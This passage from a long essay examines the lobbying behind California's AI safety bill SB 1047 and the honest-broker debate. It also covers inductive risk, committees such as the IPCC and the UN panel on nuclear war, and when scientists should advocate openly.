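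In an article replying to Li, Bengio (2024) said he had enormous respect for her scientific work but disagreed with her about the bill. Much of their disagreement was about bridging premises, such as what the bill would cost and whether it would work.

### Conflicts of interest

Dan Hendrycks, the AI researcher who directs the Center for AI Safety, also co-founded Gray Swan, a company that makes tools for testing and securing AI models. It launched publicly in July 2024, while the bill was before the legislature. Brandon Gorrell of Pirate Wires, a technology news site, argued that Hendrycks could profit from a market the bill would create. Gorrell also claimed that the centre's lobbying arm had written the bill "in all but name". Nathan Calvin, then the lobbying arm's policy counsel, had said that it gave technical advice and that state senator Scott Wiener, who introduced the bill, made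 the final decisions with his staff.

Hendrycks replied that the auditors would only check whether companies had done what they said, and that Gray Swan didn't plan to offer such audits. Gorrell pointed out that companies might still buy its tools to produce the data that auditors needed. On 25 July Gray Swan (2024) announced that Hendrycks would give up his entire stake to avoid "even the appearance of a financial conflict" and stay on as an unpaid adviser. The blog Astral Codex Ten, which supported the bill, valued the stake at about $20 million.

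Gorrell's question was fair, because a company that tests AI could profit from a law that requires testing. But that possible profit explains little about the bill. The committee listed mandatory outside audits among its own amendments in June, although a sponsor may have suggested them. If Hendrycks had wanted the law mainly to benefit the company, he would probably have kept his stake and left the campaign to others.

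Li also had a financial interest. She had founded World Labs, an AI startup backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which opposed the bill. Lovely complains in *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* that neither Fortune, which published her article, nor the members of Congress who cited her mentioned the company. Fortune (2024) reported after the veto that World Labs had raised $230 million. The bill would have applied to the company only if it spent more than 40% of that on training a single model, so the direct threat to it was small. Her investors had more at stake, and readers should have known about them.

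Yann LeCun signed the veto letter as a professor at New York University. He was also chief AI scientist at Meta, which publishes large open models of the kind the bill's opponents wanted to protect. Neither he nor Li was a stealth advocate in Pielke's sense, because both openly opposed the bill. But an open advocate can still leave out an interest that the audience would want to consider.

### The governor's reasons

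The legislature passed the final bill despite the charges against Hendrycks, by 48 votes to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Some prominent national politicians opposed it, including former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, who called it "well-intentioned but ill informed", as Fortune (2024) reported.

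In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), the governor agreed that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and rejected the view that there was no problem to solve. He objected mainly to the size threshold, because he thought smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous and a law covering only large ones could give the public a false sense of security. He also complained that the bill imposed strict standards on large systems even when people used them for basic tasks.

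Newsom therefore accepted the warning but rejected the bill as the wrong response to it. TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill* reports Wiener's complaint that Newsom criticized the bill in his veto message both for not going far enough and for going too far. The two objections can be consistent, since a threshold based on size might miss some dangerous models and cover some harmless ones.

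Newsom also said that any Californian approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Better measurements would have helped with the threshold, as the committee had admitted. But his demand comes close to the linear model, because Californians could not determine by measurement how much risk to accept or how much innovation to give up for safety.

A veto message doesn't always reveal a politician's motives. Newsom noted in the same message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and many people in the industry had lobbied him. Still, he didn't cite distrust of the scientists behind the bill as a reason for the veto, though he could have.

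### Laws and bills since the veto

Newsom asked Li and other academics to advise him on new rules. Their June 2025 report recommended more openness from AI developers, and Wiener drew on it to write a narrower bill, SB 53. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* reported that the legislature had passed the bill, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The law requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. It leaves out two of the most disputed parts of SB 1047, the yearly audits and the ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk.

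Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Lessig supported another Californian bill, SB 813, in 2025. In a letter published by Fathom, a non-profit, they and others called it the "most responsive, well-designed model yet". The four had backed two rather different bills within about a year, which is easier to understand if their evidence of danger never supported one particular law over others.

In Congress, the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require developers to test advanced models for loss of control before deploying them. The FRONTIER Act of July 2026 also had a sponsor from each party. By then, forty members of Congress, or about 7%, had publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control, up from a handful in early 2023, according to *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), an essay by the head of CeSIA, a French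 think tank on AI safety. More capable models and real incidents probably did more to raise the number than any campaign, but the increase is evidence against the idea that SB 1047 had discredited the warning.

### Does the research serve an agenda?

Some critics argue more broadly that AI risk research exists to serve a political movement or its donors. Fortune (2024) reported that when Garry Tan, chief executive of the startup investor Y Combinator, saw a list of the bill's supporters with links to effective altruism (EA), he wrote "EA just doing EA things". Open Philanthropy, a funder with ties to that movement, had given the Center for AI Safety around $10 million. Nikolas Ciminelli, an investor at Samsung Next, urged Newsom not to listen to "dogmatic thought leaders that make their livings by inspiring fear". Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, has dismissed efforts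 to communicate AI risks as "propaganda" paid for by "unaccountable dark money", according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026).

Donors influence which questions researchers study. Open Philanthropy paid for work on catastrophic risk because it took the risk seriously, much as political interest in nuclear war led *Ambio* to commission the paper by Crutzen and Birks. It would be worse if a donor or campaigner had changed a result or suppressed an unwelcome one, but none of the three critics gives an example of that in these remarks.

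An essay by an advocate, the head of CeSIA, gives better evidence that lobbying has weakened the researchers' case than the critics do. It lists "demonstrations of risks", experiments in which AI models behave dangerously, among the research its author most wants, because they persuade policymakers. The author shows one such study in every presentation to policymakers. An experiment designed to catch a model misbehaving can be sound, but it shows what a model can do under certain conditions, not how often models will do it. If donors chose studies for their effect on ministers, the published evidence would lean toward the alarming even if every paper were accurate.

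Lobbying can also lead organisations to leave out the risks. The same essay describes a joint submission that about ten organisations, most of which had called for limits on dangerous AI, made to an international consultation. They named no specific risk because they worried that officials would stop reading. CeSIA refused to sign, but it had removed the page about risks from its website to look more institutional.

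The bill's opponents also had donors and interests. Leading the Future, a network of political funds backed by venture capitalists and AI executives, claims to have raised $140 million, according to Transformer. In 2023 senior officials at the European Commission held 97 meetings about AI, of which 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and 1 with academics. If money were enough to discredit a position on AI, it would discredit the case against regulation at least as much.

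OpenAI and much of the rest of Big Tech opposed SB 1047, which counts against a different theory, that large AI companies wanted the bill in order to burden their smaller competitors. Shivani Mitra of Nous Research, a startup, called the bill "an attempt at regulatory capture by powerful monopolies".

### Too few advocates, or too much advocacy?

People who fear an AI catastrophe disagree about whether their field should lobby more. Supporters of more lobbying often cite an estimate that American AI governance has more than three researchers for every advocate. The estimate comes from the executive director of the Center for AI Policy, a Washington group that lobbied Congress for strict safety laws, including a licensing system.

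In 2025 the director used the websites of relevant organisations, and to some extent LinkedIn, to sort their staff by job title. Analysts and fellows counted as researchers, and people in government relations or communications as advocates. Managers and support staff counted partly as each. The count excluded government employees and researchers working on technical alignment. The totals were 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, a ratio of 3.6 to 1.

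The director made some snap judgements about who belonged on the list and did not publish it. The count also omits the center's own ten staff, because the director expected them to lose their jobs. Counting them all as advocates would lower the ratio to about 3.1 to one. A former staff member thought five to one was more realistic.

A ratio cannot show that the field needs more advocates, whatever the exact figure. To support that claim, the director also argued that governance research reduces risk only if somebody persuades decision-makers to use it, so a small team of advocates cannot make use of a large supply of research. This argument is sensible if researchers already know which laws to recommend, but SB 1047 suggests that they didn't entirely know. Its supporters could not show which models were dangerous enough to regulate, and Newsom based his main objection on this.

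The Center for AI Policy closed in 2025 because it ran out of money. In two years it had held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff, and offices had accepted its changes to draft bills in three cases. A former staff member blamed the closure partly on the group's own hiring mistakes and partly on donors, who held advocacy to a higher standard than research. Some donors feared that advocacy would make AI safety a partisan issue or lock in a bad law. The closure shows how cautious donors were, but it is poor evidence about whether lobbying works, since the group admitted that it didn't really know what effect it had had.

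CeSIA's head would like at least as many advocates as researchers, and acknowledges a personal stake. The essay concedes that international institutions invite CeSIA partly because they see it as a serious technical organisation, and that pure advocacy groups get less access. It therefore proposes dividing the work between organisations, with some advising from inside and others campaigning from outside.

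Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argues in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* (2025) that politicians no longer see safety experts as neutral. Anyone can look up which side an expert took on California's SB 1047, and he thinks this is enough to discredit many of them in a polarised setting. He also thinks Republicans now associate AI safety with the Biden administration, and he advises against fighting over another state bill. Alex McCoy of Humans First, an advocacy group, told Transformer that Congress would legislate on AI anyway and would leave out the concerns of people who avoided politics.

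Leicht's fear is plausible, given how *Nature*'s endorsement of Biden affected Trump supporters, but he names no official who rejected a finding because of SB 1047. The bill didn't divide people neatly by party. Pelosi opposed it, while the head of legal at Elon Musk's company xAI signed the employees' statement in support. Republicans did have a reason for suspicion, because Semafor's *AI safety bill driven by fears Trump would reverse efforts to rein in technology* (2024) reported that the bill's backers expected Donald Trump to undo federal rules. But Republicans later sponsored their own safety bills.

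Campaigning can harm a research organisation more directly. The Center for AI Safety parted with its director of public engagement, John Sherman, a little over two weeks after hiring him. Clips had surfaced of him telling podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the companies' laboratories. He said he regretted the words, but anyone who wanted to portray the centre's researchers as fanatics could now quote a member of its staff.

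### A defeated bill or a discredited finding

A bill can fail while officials still believe the research behind it. To learn whether lobbying had weakened that belief, someone would have to ask legislators before and after a campaign how likely they think a catastrophe is and whether they support the bill. If lobbying had discredited the research, estimates of the danger would fall among legislators who learned of the lobbying, whereas if legislators simply disliked the bill, support would fall while the estimates held steady. An experiment could go further by showing legislative staff the same test result, attributed for some to a group that had lobbied for SB 1047 and for others to one that hadn't.

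Neither method would show whether lobbying makes the findings less sound. To check that, groups that lobby for regulation, groups that lobby against it and groups that do neither could test the same AI models in the same way. If the results consistently varied with the groups' politics, at least some of the results would be biased, and outside reviewers could look for the cause in the methods.

Without such measurements, the evidence is indirect. Lobbying gave opponents something to criticize, especially in the weeks before Hendrycks gave up his stake, and it probably reduced trust in researchers somewhat among people who already disliked regulation. There is little sign of a wider loss of belief. The legislature passed the bill, the governor who vetoed it accepted the danger, and politicians of both parties later proposed safety laws. But concern about AI was rising for other reasons throughout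 this period, so lobbying could have slowed the rise without anyone noticing.

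## Can any scientist be an honest broker?

An honest broker sets out the options and leaves the choice to others. Some critics think nobody can do this, for three reasons. Scientists' values affect the findings a broker passes on, a broker has to choose which options to list and how to describe them, and everyone who advises a government has interests. If the critics are right, scientists who try to be brokers may only learn to hide their advocacy better.

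### How much evidence is enough?

The value-free ideal is the view that moral and political values should play no part in judging whether evidence supports a hypothesis. Scientists who accept it can still let values guide what they study and how they treat people in their experiments.

In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that the ideal is impossible. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist must decide when it is strong enough to accept the hypothesis, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. Someone testing whether a drug contains a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient should demand more evidence than someone checking belt buckles for defects. Rudner wondered how sure the physicists who built the first atomic bomb had needed to be that it would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether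 they had asked themselves the question in that form.

Philosophers call this problem inductive risk: the risk of wrongly accepting or wrongly rejecting a hypothesis, given what each error would cost. A short calculation shows how the costs set the standard of evidence. Suppose a scientist must either sound an alarm or stay silent. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of missing a real danger. Sounding the alarm has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*, and staying silent has an expected cost of *pM*. The alarm is the better choice when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which means when

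*p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*).

| How bad a missed danger is, compared with a false alarm | Sound the alarm above |
|---|---|
| Equally bad | 50% |
| 9 times as bad | 10% |
| 99 times as bad | 1% |
| 1 million times as bad | about 0.0001% |

The asteroid network's two thresholds happen to match the middle rows. Its 1% threshold for a warning makes sense if missing an impact is 99 times as bad as issuing a needless notice. Its 10% threshold for planning on the ground makes sense if missing an impact is 9 times as bad as planning needlessly. Planning costs more than issuing a notice, so it should have the higher threshold, though the astronomers may have chosen 1% and 10% just because they are round numbers.

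When the chance of impact peaked at 3.1%, someone using the 1% cutoff would have issued a warning and someone using the 10% cutoff would not, even if they agreed on every observation and calculation.

A low cutoff also means that most alarms will be false. Of 100 dangers that each have a 1% chance of being real, about 99 will turn out not to be, even if the scientists have done everything right. If, as Sagan believed, extinction is a million times worse than a war that kills hundreds of millions, the cutoff could fall so low that almost any conceivable route to extinction would justify an alarm. But *F* would not stay fixed if scientists sounded alarms that often, because each false alarm would make people less likely to listen to the next.

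In *Values in Science*, the philosopher Heather Douglas builds on Rudner's point to argue that scientists have a duty to consider what would happen if they were wrong. People rely on what scientists tell them, and scientists, like everyone else, should not be reckless or negligent. Standards of evidence already vary with the consequences. Particle physicists can demand very strong evidence because hardly anyone suffers while they wait for it, whereas doctors may accept weaker evidence for a treatment if the disease is deadly and there is no other treatment.

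Douglas also finds inductive risk in earlier stages of research, such as classifying ambiguous data. One of her main examples is research on whether dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants, cause cancer. Scientists have to interpret unclear data and choose between a model with a safe dose and one in which even small doses carry some risk. If they wrongly choose the first, people may get cancer, and if they wrongly choose the second, regulators may close useful businesses unnecessarily.

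None of this lets scientists believe whatever suits them. Roussos quotes Douglas's remark that "values are not evidence; wishing does not make it so". In Douglas's view, scientists may use values to help decide how much evidence is enough, but not as a substitute for evidence.

### Can scientists leave the cutoff to others?

An obvious reply is that the scientist should report the probability and let a politician choose the cutoff. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey argued in 1956 that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses and never accept or reject them. Rudner had already argued that assigning a probability itself involves accepting a hypothesis. A scientist who reports a probability of 3% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 3%, and must have decided that the evidence for that figure was good enough.

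Gregor Betz's *In defence of the value free ideal* (2013) offers a better version of the reply. Scientists can give a range instead of an exact probability, show how the result changes under different methods, or list the outcomes they can't rule out. If a statement is still too uncertain, they can weaken it until it is as secure as the statement that plutonium is toxic. Betz imagines a "frank scientist" who tells policymakers which consequences of each policy are possible and which she can exclude, and leaves them to decide how cautious to be.

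Betz's model is a guidance note for Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change authors. It distinguishes six levels of knowledge, from processes that scientists barely understand to quantities for which they can give a full probability distribution. At the lowest level, they can report that they know very little. Betz admits that even a weakened statement could be wrong, but he thinks the remaining doubt is too small to affect any decision.

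In *For Values in Science*, the philosopher Matthew Brown collects several answers to this defence. One, which builds on Rudner's point, is that a statement about uncertainty is itself uncertain, and so is a statement about that uncertainty. Brown acknowledges that this matters less in practice, because the doubts may shrink at each step.

His second answer is that research involves too many choices to hand them all over. Suppose a nuclear winter model has ten uncertain inputs, such as the amount of fuel in a city, and the researchers try a low, a middle and a high value for each. That gives 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations. No minister will read that many results, so the researchers have to summarise them, and their summary could make the danger look larger or smaller.

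The third answer is the most damaging to Betz's argument. Scientists can make a statement safer by making it vaguer, but a vague statement may be useless. In the dam example, where failure would cause a loss of 1,000, suppose the engineer puts the chance of failure between 7% and 15%. The expected loss from doing nothing is then between 70 and 150, and reinforcing the dam is the best option throughout that range. A more cautious engineer might say "between 1% and 40%". The expected loss would then be between 10 and 400, and doing nothing, reinforcing or draining could each be best. The second engineer is less likely to be wrong but has given the council almost no help. How much certainty to give up for a useful answer depends partly on what the council stands to lose, and Brown concludes that this choice requires values too.

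The engineer could report both ranges and say how confident to be in each. That would give the council most of what it needs, although the engineer would still have to choose how to calculate the ranges. Betz therefore shows how scientists can hand over the biggest value judgement, the cutoff, but not that their advice can be completely free of values. If the engineer reports "about 3%" instead of only "the danger is real", the council can apply its own cutoff rather than accept the engineer's.

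### Does a broker need value-free science?

Pielke thinks the value-free ideal is a myth, but he also thinks Douglas gives scientists too much freedom. In *The Myth of Objective Scientists*, a 2011 review for *Issues in Science and Technology*, he discusses her example of an air pollutant. Deaths from respiratory disease are higher where the pollutant is present, but nobody has shown that it causes them. Douglas argues that if controlling the pollutant is cheap, a scientist may responsibly acknowledge the uncertainty and still suggest that there is enough evidence to claim that the pollutant contributes to the deaths.

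Pielke objects that this lets the cost of a policy decide what the evidence shows. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the pollutant causes deaths. In a country where missing the danger would be three times as bad as controlling a harmless substance, the cutoff formula gives 25%, so a scientist following Douglas could accept the claim. In a country where control costs more and the two errors are equally bad, the cutoff is 50%. Officials there should not act on a 30% chance, but they might if they hear only that "the evidence supports the claim".

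Pielke wants policymakers to ask different questions, such as what scientists know about the pollutant's health effects at various concentrations, or what each possible regulation would achieve. Scientists would answer and state the uncertainty clearly. They may still recommend action on weak evidence, as long as they say they are doing so. He calls the goal "value-transparent science".

In practice, this is close to Betz's frank scientist. It is also closer to Douglas's view than Pielke suggests, since Douglas, as Betz notes, also favours findings of the form "if you accept these values, then this follows". All three would probably be content with a scientist who said, "I put the chance at 30%, and I would act on that because control is cheap."

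The honest broker doesn't depend on the value-free ideal. Pielke's table puts the broker under the stakeholder model, in which science relevant to policy is not free of values. The science arbiter depends on the ideal more, because an arbiter offers answers as facts that people with any values can use. A broker only needs other people to be able to see where values affected the findings and how different values would change them.

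Scientists can be open only about the judgements they notice, though, and the British advisers who called travel restrictions "draconian" apparently didn't notice theirs. Openness also addresses only one of two democratic concerns Roussos describes. The first is that voters did not choose scientists' values, so those values should not steer policy. If scientists state their values, elected officials can substitute their own. The second comes from the sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois, who held that the public would trust science, and let it guide policy, only if scientists sought nothing but the truth. A scientist who openly admits to other values might lose that trust.

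### Which options belong on the list?

Pielke's broker can describe every restaurant in a town, but nobody has a complete list of policies for preventing a nuclear war. The broker has to leave most of them out, and those omissions can determine which policy is chosen even if everything the broker says is true. When the council considered only doing nothing, draining the reservoir and reinforcing the dam, reinforcing the dam was the best option. Then somebody suggested lowering the water level, which was better than all three.

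The wording matters too. An engineer could truthfully say that reinforcing the dam "halves the risk" or that it "leaves a one-in-twenty chance of disaster". Councillors will probably like the option more if they hear the first description.

Roussos adds that scientists do much more than supply probabilities. They propose policies, help officials decide which questions are relevant, and explain difficult systems with analogies and simplified scenarios. All of these direct attention to some things and away from others. *Finding the balance between science and values in public engagement about climate change*, a post on a University of British Columbia blog, makes a similar point about newspaper articles. In 700 words, nobody could explain how hard it is to estimate the effect of storm preparation on the cost of storm damage, let alone cover all the other research. A writer can put the details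 online, but still has to choose what goes in the article.

This objection rules out a perfectly neutral list, but some lists are still fairer than others. The broker can explain why some options are missing, let others add to the list, and ask each option's supporters whether its description is fair. In his 2015 post, Pielke complained that people fixate on the word "honest", when what matters is the commitment to clarify what a decision-maker could do. A broker who has opinions can still keep that commitment.

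### The unicorn and the lobbyist

In a 2008 review of *The Honest Broker* for Issues in Science and Technology, Bruce Smith doubted that honest brokers exist. He defined one as someone with no institutional self-interest, agenda or predisposing values, "in short, a unicorn", and said that nobody had ever seen one in Washington.

Smith supported his view of Washington with a story from a 2003 conference on scientific advice to Congress. He asked two staff directors of a congressional science committee, one Republican and one Democrat, where they most often turned for scientific advice, giving them options that included committee staff, think tanks and university scientists. Both said they would ask their favourite lobbyist. They explained that a good lobbyist understood the subject, knew what Congress had to decide, answered quickly and presented both sides fairly. Lobbyists who gave them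 bad information would ruin their own reputations.

This is an anecdote about two people, and Smith published it five years later. But if it is typical, it counts against his own definition. The lobbyist had a paying client and a clear agenda, and still did much of a broker's work. The lobbyist stayed accurate because they expected to need the same staff to listen again. Pielke defines brokers by how they affect the range of options, so they can have interests as long as they also have a reason to describe the options fairly.

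Relying on lobbyists has a weakness when the danger is a catastrophe, because lobbyists work for people who can pay them. Many of the people who would suffer most from a future disaster are too young to hire a lobbyist, or not yet born. Two lobbyists on opposite sides of a dispute may also both leave out an option that neither client wants.

Smith also complained that Pielke's categories blur in real cases. He asked whether the IPCC was an adviser or broker that had slipped into stealth advocacy, or whether it played all of these roles in different parts of its work. The second is more likely, but it is less of a problem than Smith thought, because the categories work better for statements than for people or institutions. Sagan, for example, played several roles within a few months, and it was still possible to tell which of his statements were advocacy.

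Smith's other criticism is harder to answer. He thought that scientists play only a small part in policymaking, and that politicians assume everyone has an interest and aren't troubled by it. If he was right, stealth advocacy would fool few officials and do less damage than Pielke fears. But some officials used nuclear winter researchers' politics as an excuse to ignore their results, so they cared more about interests than Smith supposed.

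### What committees can and cannot fix

Pielke largely agrees that individuals make poor brokers, and thinks brokering is "best done by committee". According to a review in the journal *Minerva*, quoted on the blog Impact Analysis (2009), the US Office of Technology Assessment acted as a broker by publishing reports that identified a range of policies and showed how each related to disagreements about both science and policy.

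A committee can reduce its members' individual errors by averaging their estimates, but it can't reduce the errors they share this way. Suppose 16 experts estimate the chance that a dam will fail. Each makes an individual error, typically of 8 percentage points, and all of them also overestimate the chance by 5 points because they trained in the same school of engineering. If their individual errors are independent, averaging cuts that part of the error to about 2 points (8 divided by the square root of 16). The shared error of 5 points remains, however many engineers from the same school join. A committee therefore needs members who are likely to make different mistakes.

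The argument from inductive risk gives a reason to expect that the policy preferences of an advisory panel's members will sometimes influence their assessment of the science. A panel made up entirely of people who dread false alarms will demand more evidence than a panel of people who dread missing a real threat, even if everyone on both panels is honest. This is hard to square with Pielke's view of how governments choose committee members. According to Adler, Pielke has little sympathy for complaints that presidents "stack" panels with people who share their politics. He argues that politics will always influence appointments, and that members' policy preferences should not affect how they assess the science.

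### The IPCC

The IPCC is about as broad as a scientific committee can be. Hundreds of scientists from many countries write its reports, and government delegates approve the summaries for policymakers line by line. Its stated aim is to inform policy without prescribing it. Yet Pielke accused it of stealth advocacy, which Smith took to mean slipping in assumptions that favour certain policies while claiming to offer only science. Smith pointed out that Pielke's own remedy for stealth advocacy was a committee with many viewpoints, and asked, "isn't this exactly what the IPCC is?"

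If Pielke's accusation is right, a broad membership doesn't prevent stealth advocacy, and if it is wrong, the IPCC is a better example of what he wants than he admits. Either way, he needs a second condition. Adler quotes him as saying that brokering is more likely to come from "institutional commitments to expanding or clarifying the scope of choice" than from the choices of individual scientists. By that standard the IPCC is a mixture, because its authors are arbiters when they estimate how much the world will warm and do some of a broker's work when they compare ways of cutting emissions.

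The guidance that Betz admires helps with the first task because it tells authors how to express uncertainty, but it doesn't tell them which policies to compare. Betz also doesn't claim that the authors follow it consistently.

### The UN panel on nuclear war

In December 2024 the UN General Assembly's *Nuclear war effects and scientific research* (2024) created an independent panel of 21 scientists to report on Sagan's subject, the effects of a nuclear war. The resolution passed by 136 votes to 3, with 29 abstentions. In an earlier committee vote, according to Reaching Critical Will's *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war* (2024), France, Russia and the United Kingdom voted against it, China voted in favour, and the United States abstained.

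The panel's task is to examine the physical effects and social consequences of a nuclear war over days, weeks and decades. It can review existing studies and commission new ones, and it must identify where scientists agree and where they need more research. Its members serve in a personal capacity and work free from political influence.

This is an arbiter's mandate. It covers what a nuclear war would do, but not what governments should do to prevent one or how the possible policies compare. The members can therefore leave unresolved the main dispute between Sagan and Richard Perle, over whether a strong nuclear force prevents war. Even a perfect forecast of the temperature after a war would not show whether deep cuts in arsenals make a war more or less likely.

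The General Assembly did take a position on policy in the same resolution, calling on all states to renew their commitment to disarmament and stating that eliminating nuclear weapons is the most effective guarantee against nuclear war. It also made the whole resolution the panel's terms of reference. The scientists' mandate to study the facts therefore comes from a document that already contains a policy conclusion, although their task does not require them to defend it.

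The panel's members are more varied than the politics of the resolution might suggest. *Secretary-General Announces Members of Independent Scientific Panel on Effects of Nuclear War*, from the United Nations, lists Manvendra Dubey of Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory whose researchers found no nuclear winter when they simulated a war between India and Pakistan. Zhao Wuwen comes from the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which develops China's nuclear weapons. Other members have ties to the movement against nuclear weapons. Sébastien Philippe advises the parties to the treaty that bans them. Masao Tomonaga, a doctor who survived the bombing of Nagasaki, leads the local branch of International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War. The rest include specialists in radiation, the atmosphere, farming, animal health and supply chains.

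People with such different backgrounds are less likely to make the same errors. They should be quick to notice each other's assumptions about, say, how much of a city would burn. But most of them are natural or medical scientists, and a panel comparing defence policies would need more experts on military strategy.

After the panel's first meeting in September 2025, Tomonaga told reporters that the members hoped to influence nuclear states by showing that a nuclear war "would annihilate the human race", according to The Japan Times. He also criticised nuclear deterrence. He was open about his views, and few people have more right to them. But whether a nuclear war would kill everyone is one of the questions the panel must assess, and the claim had little support when biologists made it in 1983. Anyone who dislikes the final report can now say that a member announced its conclusion two years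 in advance.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, has been more careful. In *Side Event on the Independent Scientific Panel* (Nakamitsu, 2026), she said that the goal was not to be alarmist, but that people must understand the "true costs" of deterrence policies and of possessing nuclear weapons. She wanted these costs communicated "non-politically" to policymakers, decision-makers and the public. But supporters of deterrence believe it also prevents wars, and the panel has no mandate to estimate that benefit. A report on the costs alone could therefore describe deterrence unfairly, even if every detail were accurate.

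The British government had other objections to the panel. In *The devastating consequences of a nuclear war are already clear*, Riley explained that the UK had voted against it because the facts were well known, a panel could not produce new evidence, and its objectives were "ill-defined and ambiguous". The first two reasons are weak. Everyone knows that a nuclear war would be terrible, but in 2025 the US National Academies found large gaps in what scientists know about fires, fuel and smoke. These gaps leave it unclear whether a war would ruin harvests in countries far from the fighting, and the panel can commission studies to narrow them.

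The panel's members chose a Mexican physicist, Ana María Cetto, as chair. *Briefing by Prof. Ana María Cetto* (2025) described three working groups. One studies blast, fire, radiation and climate, another the direct effects on people, farming and ecosystems, and the third the knock-on effects on economies and governments. In April 2026 the panel's supporters held a consultation in New York, where participants suggested using the panel's findings in disarmament negotiations, according to Human Rights Now's *Report on the Side Event at the 2026 NPT Review Conference II* (2026). A further session was due to begin in Geneva on 14 September. In November Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026) described the assessment as continuing. The General Assembly will consider the final report in 2027.

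So far, the panel is evidence that governments will set up a broad committee of arbiters, as they did for the International AI Safety Report, but not that committees make good brokers. To act as a broker, a committee would have to compare large arsenals, deep cuts, different targets and missile defence, including the chance of war under each. It might also add options that neither hawks nor doves usually promote. For example, in a series published by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in May 2026, the food security expert Florian Ulrich Jehn argued that countries without nuclear weapons could reasonably prepare their food supplies for a nuclear winter, an option that governments could consider even if they disagree about deterrence.

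### Is Pielke an honest broker?

Critics have long accused Pielke of being an advocate on climate change himself, mainly over his claims about extreme weather. He has told Congress that disasters caused by hurricanes, floods, tornadoes and droughts have not increased over the long periods that matter for detecting climate change, and opponents of climate policy often cite him.

In February 2014 John Holdren, President Obama's science adviser, published a criticism of Pielke's testimony on drought. Pielke had quoted a government report's statement that American droughts had mostly become shorter and less frequent over the previous century. Holdren objected that Pielke had left out the next sentence, which made an exception for the Southwest and parts of the interior West. Pielke replied that his testimony was consistent with the IPCC and other mainstream assessments. A year later a Democratic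 congressman, Raúl Grijalva, asked the University of Colorado for details of Pielke's outside funding. Pielke said he had never received money from fossil fuel companies.

Not all of his reviewers saw him as partisan. Smith, who disliked much of the book, called him fair-minded and cautious on climate change and thought he might even qualify as an honest broker himself.

Pielke generally answers the charge of hypocrisy by saying that he never promised to be a broker all the time. He openly campaigns for a carbon tax, which fits badly with the idea that he opposes climate policy. His answer is consistent with his book, but it doesn't address the charge of stealth advocacy. His own broad standard for stealth advocacy covers any scientific statement on a deeply political issue made without its political context. Some of his statements about disasters would meet that standard, as would many of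 his critics' statements.

Pielke fares better under the narrower definition of advocacy, which requires a recommendation. He was acting as an arbiter when he told Congress that droughts have not become more common across the country, because that statement doesn't recommend a policy. His dispute with Holdren is about whether he arbitrated well. An arbiter who quotes a general trend but omits the main exception gives an incomplete answer, especially to senators from the Southwest. The exception was only one sentence long, which weakens a possible reply from Pielke that no witness can include everything.

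## When should a scientist advocate openly?

A scientist who could be a good honest broker might still do more good by taking a side. In her American Scientist review of Pielke's book, Sheila Jasanoff argued that science doesn't always serve the public best by widening the choice of policies. Other writers go further and say that scientists who know of a grave danger have a duty to campaign against it.

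### When fewer options are better

Pielke's advice on choosing a role requires scientists to distinguish tornado politics, where people need facts, from abortion politics, where they disagree about values. Jasanoff objects that the boundary moves as scientists learn more. For example, people used to tolerate heavy fossil fuel use as a lifestyle choice, but now that they know what it does to the climate, many think it should be discouraged or even punished.

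She also says that, given modern biology, no one can still justify racial discrimination, because skin colour isn't associated with significant differences in ability or behaviour. That research refuted a factual claim that some people had used to defend discrimination. But the belief that people deserve equal treatment is a value, and people could hold it without the research. New knowledge often turns part of a dispute about values into a question of fact, while the rest remains a dispute about values.

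Jasanoff also gives the example of cell reprogramming, a technique researchers were learning in 2008 that promised a substitute for embryonic stem cells. With a good substitute, both sides could accept the medical research without agreeing about the moral status of the embryo. This example supports Pielke's argument as much as Jasanoff's, because the technique would calm the dispute by adding an option.

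Pielke could accept that the boundary moves and still tell scientists to check which side of it a dispute is on today. That advice is harder to follow when a scientist's own work may move the boundary. Countries far from any fighting learned from the nuclear winter research that they had a stake in nuclear strategy, so the scientists who reported it changed the dispute they were entering.

Jasanoff also argues that in the most bitter conflicts over values, experts may help most by narrowing the options. Her example is the British committee on embryo research chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock, which reported in 1984. It proposed letting researchers experiment on embryos up to 14 days old, under state regulation. This gave scientists room to work and people with moral doubts a firm limit, which Parliament later made law. Jasanoff thinks this kind of agreement among experts can take the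 politics out of a paralysing conflict.

Someone who thinks an embryo is a person from conception has no reason to prefer day 14 to day zero. The committee therefore produced a rule that most people could accept but did not settle the moral disagreement.

Pielke could reply that the 14-day limit gave Parliament a middle course between a ban and unrestricted research, so the committee had clarified the choice before it recommended anything. He could also point out that under his definition, which Alvarez quotes in *What Role for Experts in the Climate Debate*, a broker clarifies the available choices and only "at times" seeks to expand them. A committee that openly recommends one policy is also an issue advocate, a role that Pielke accepts.

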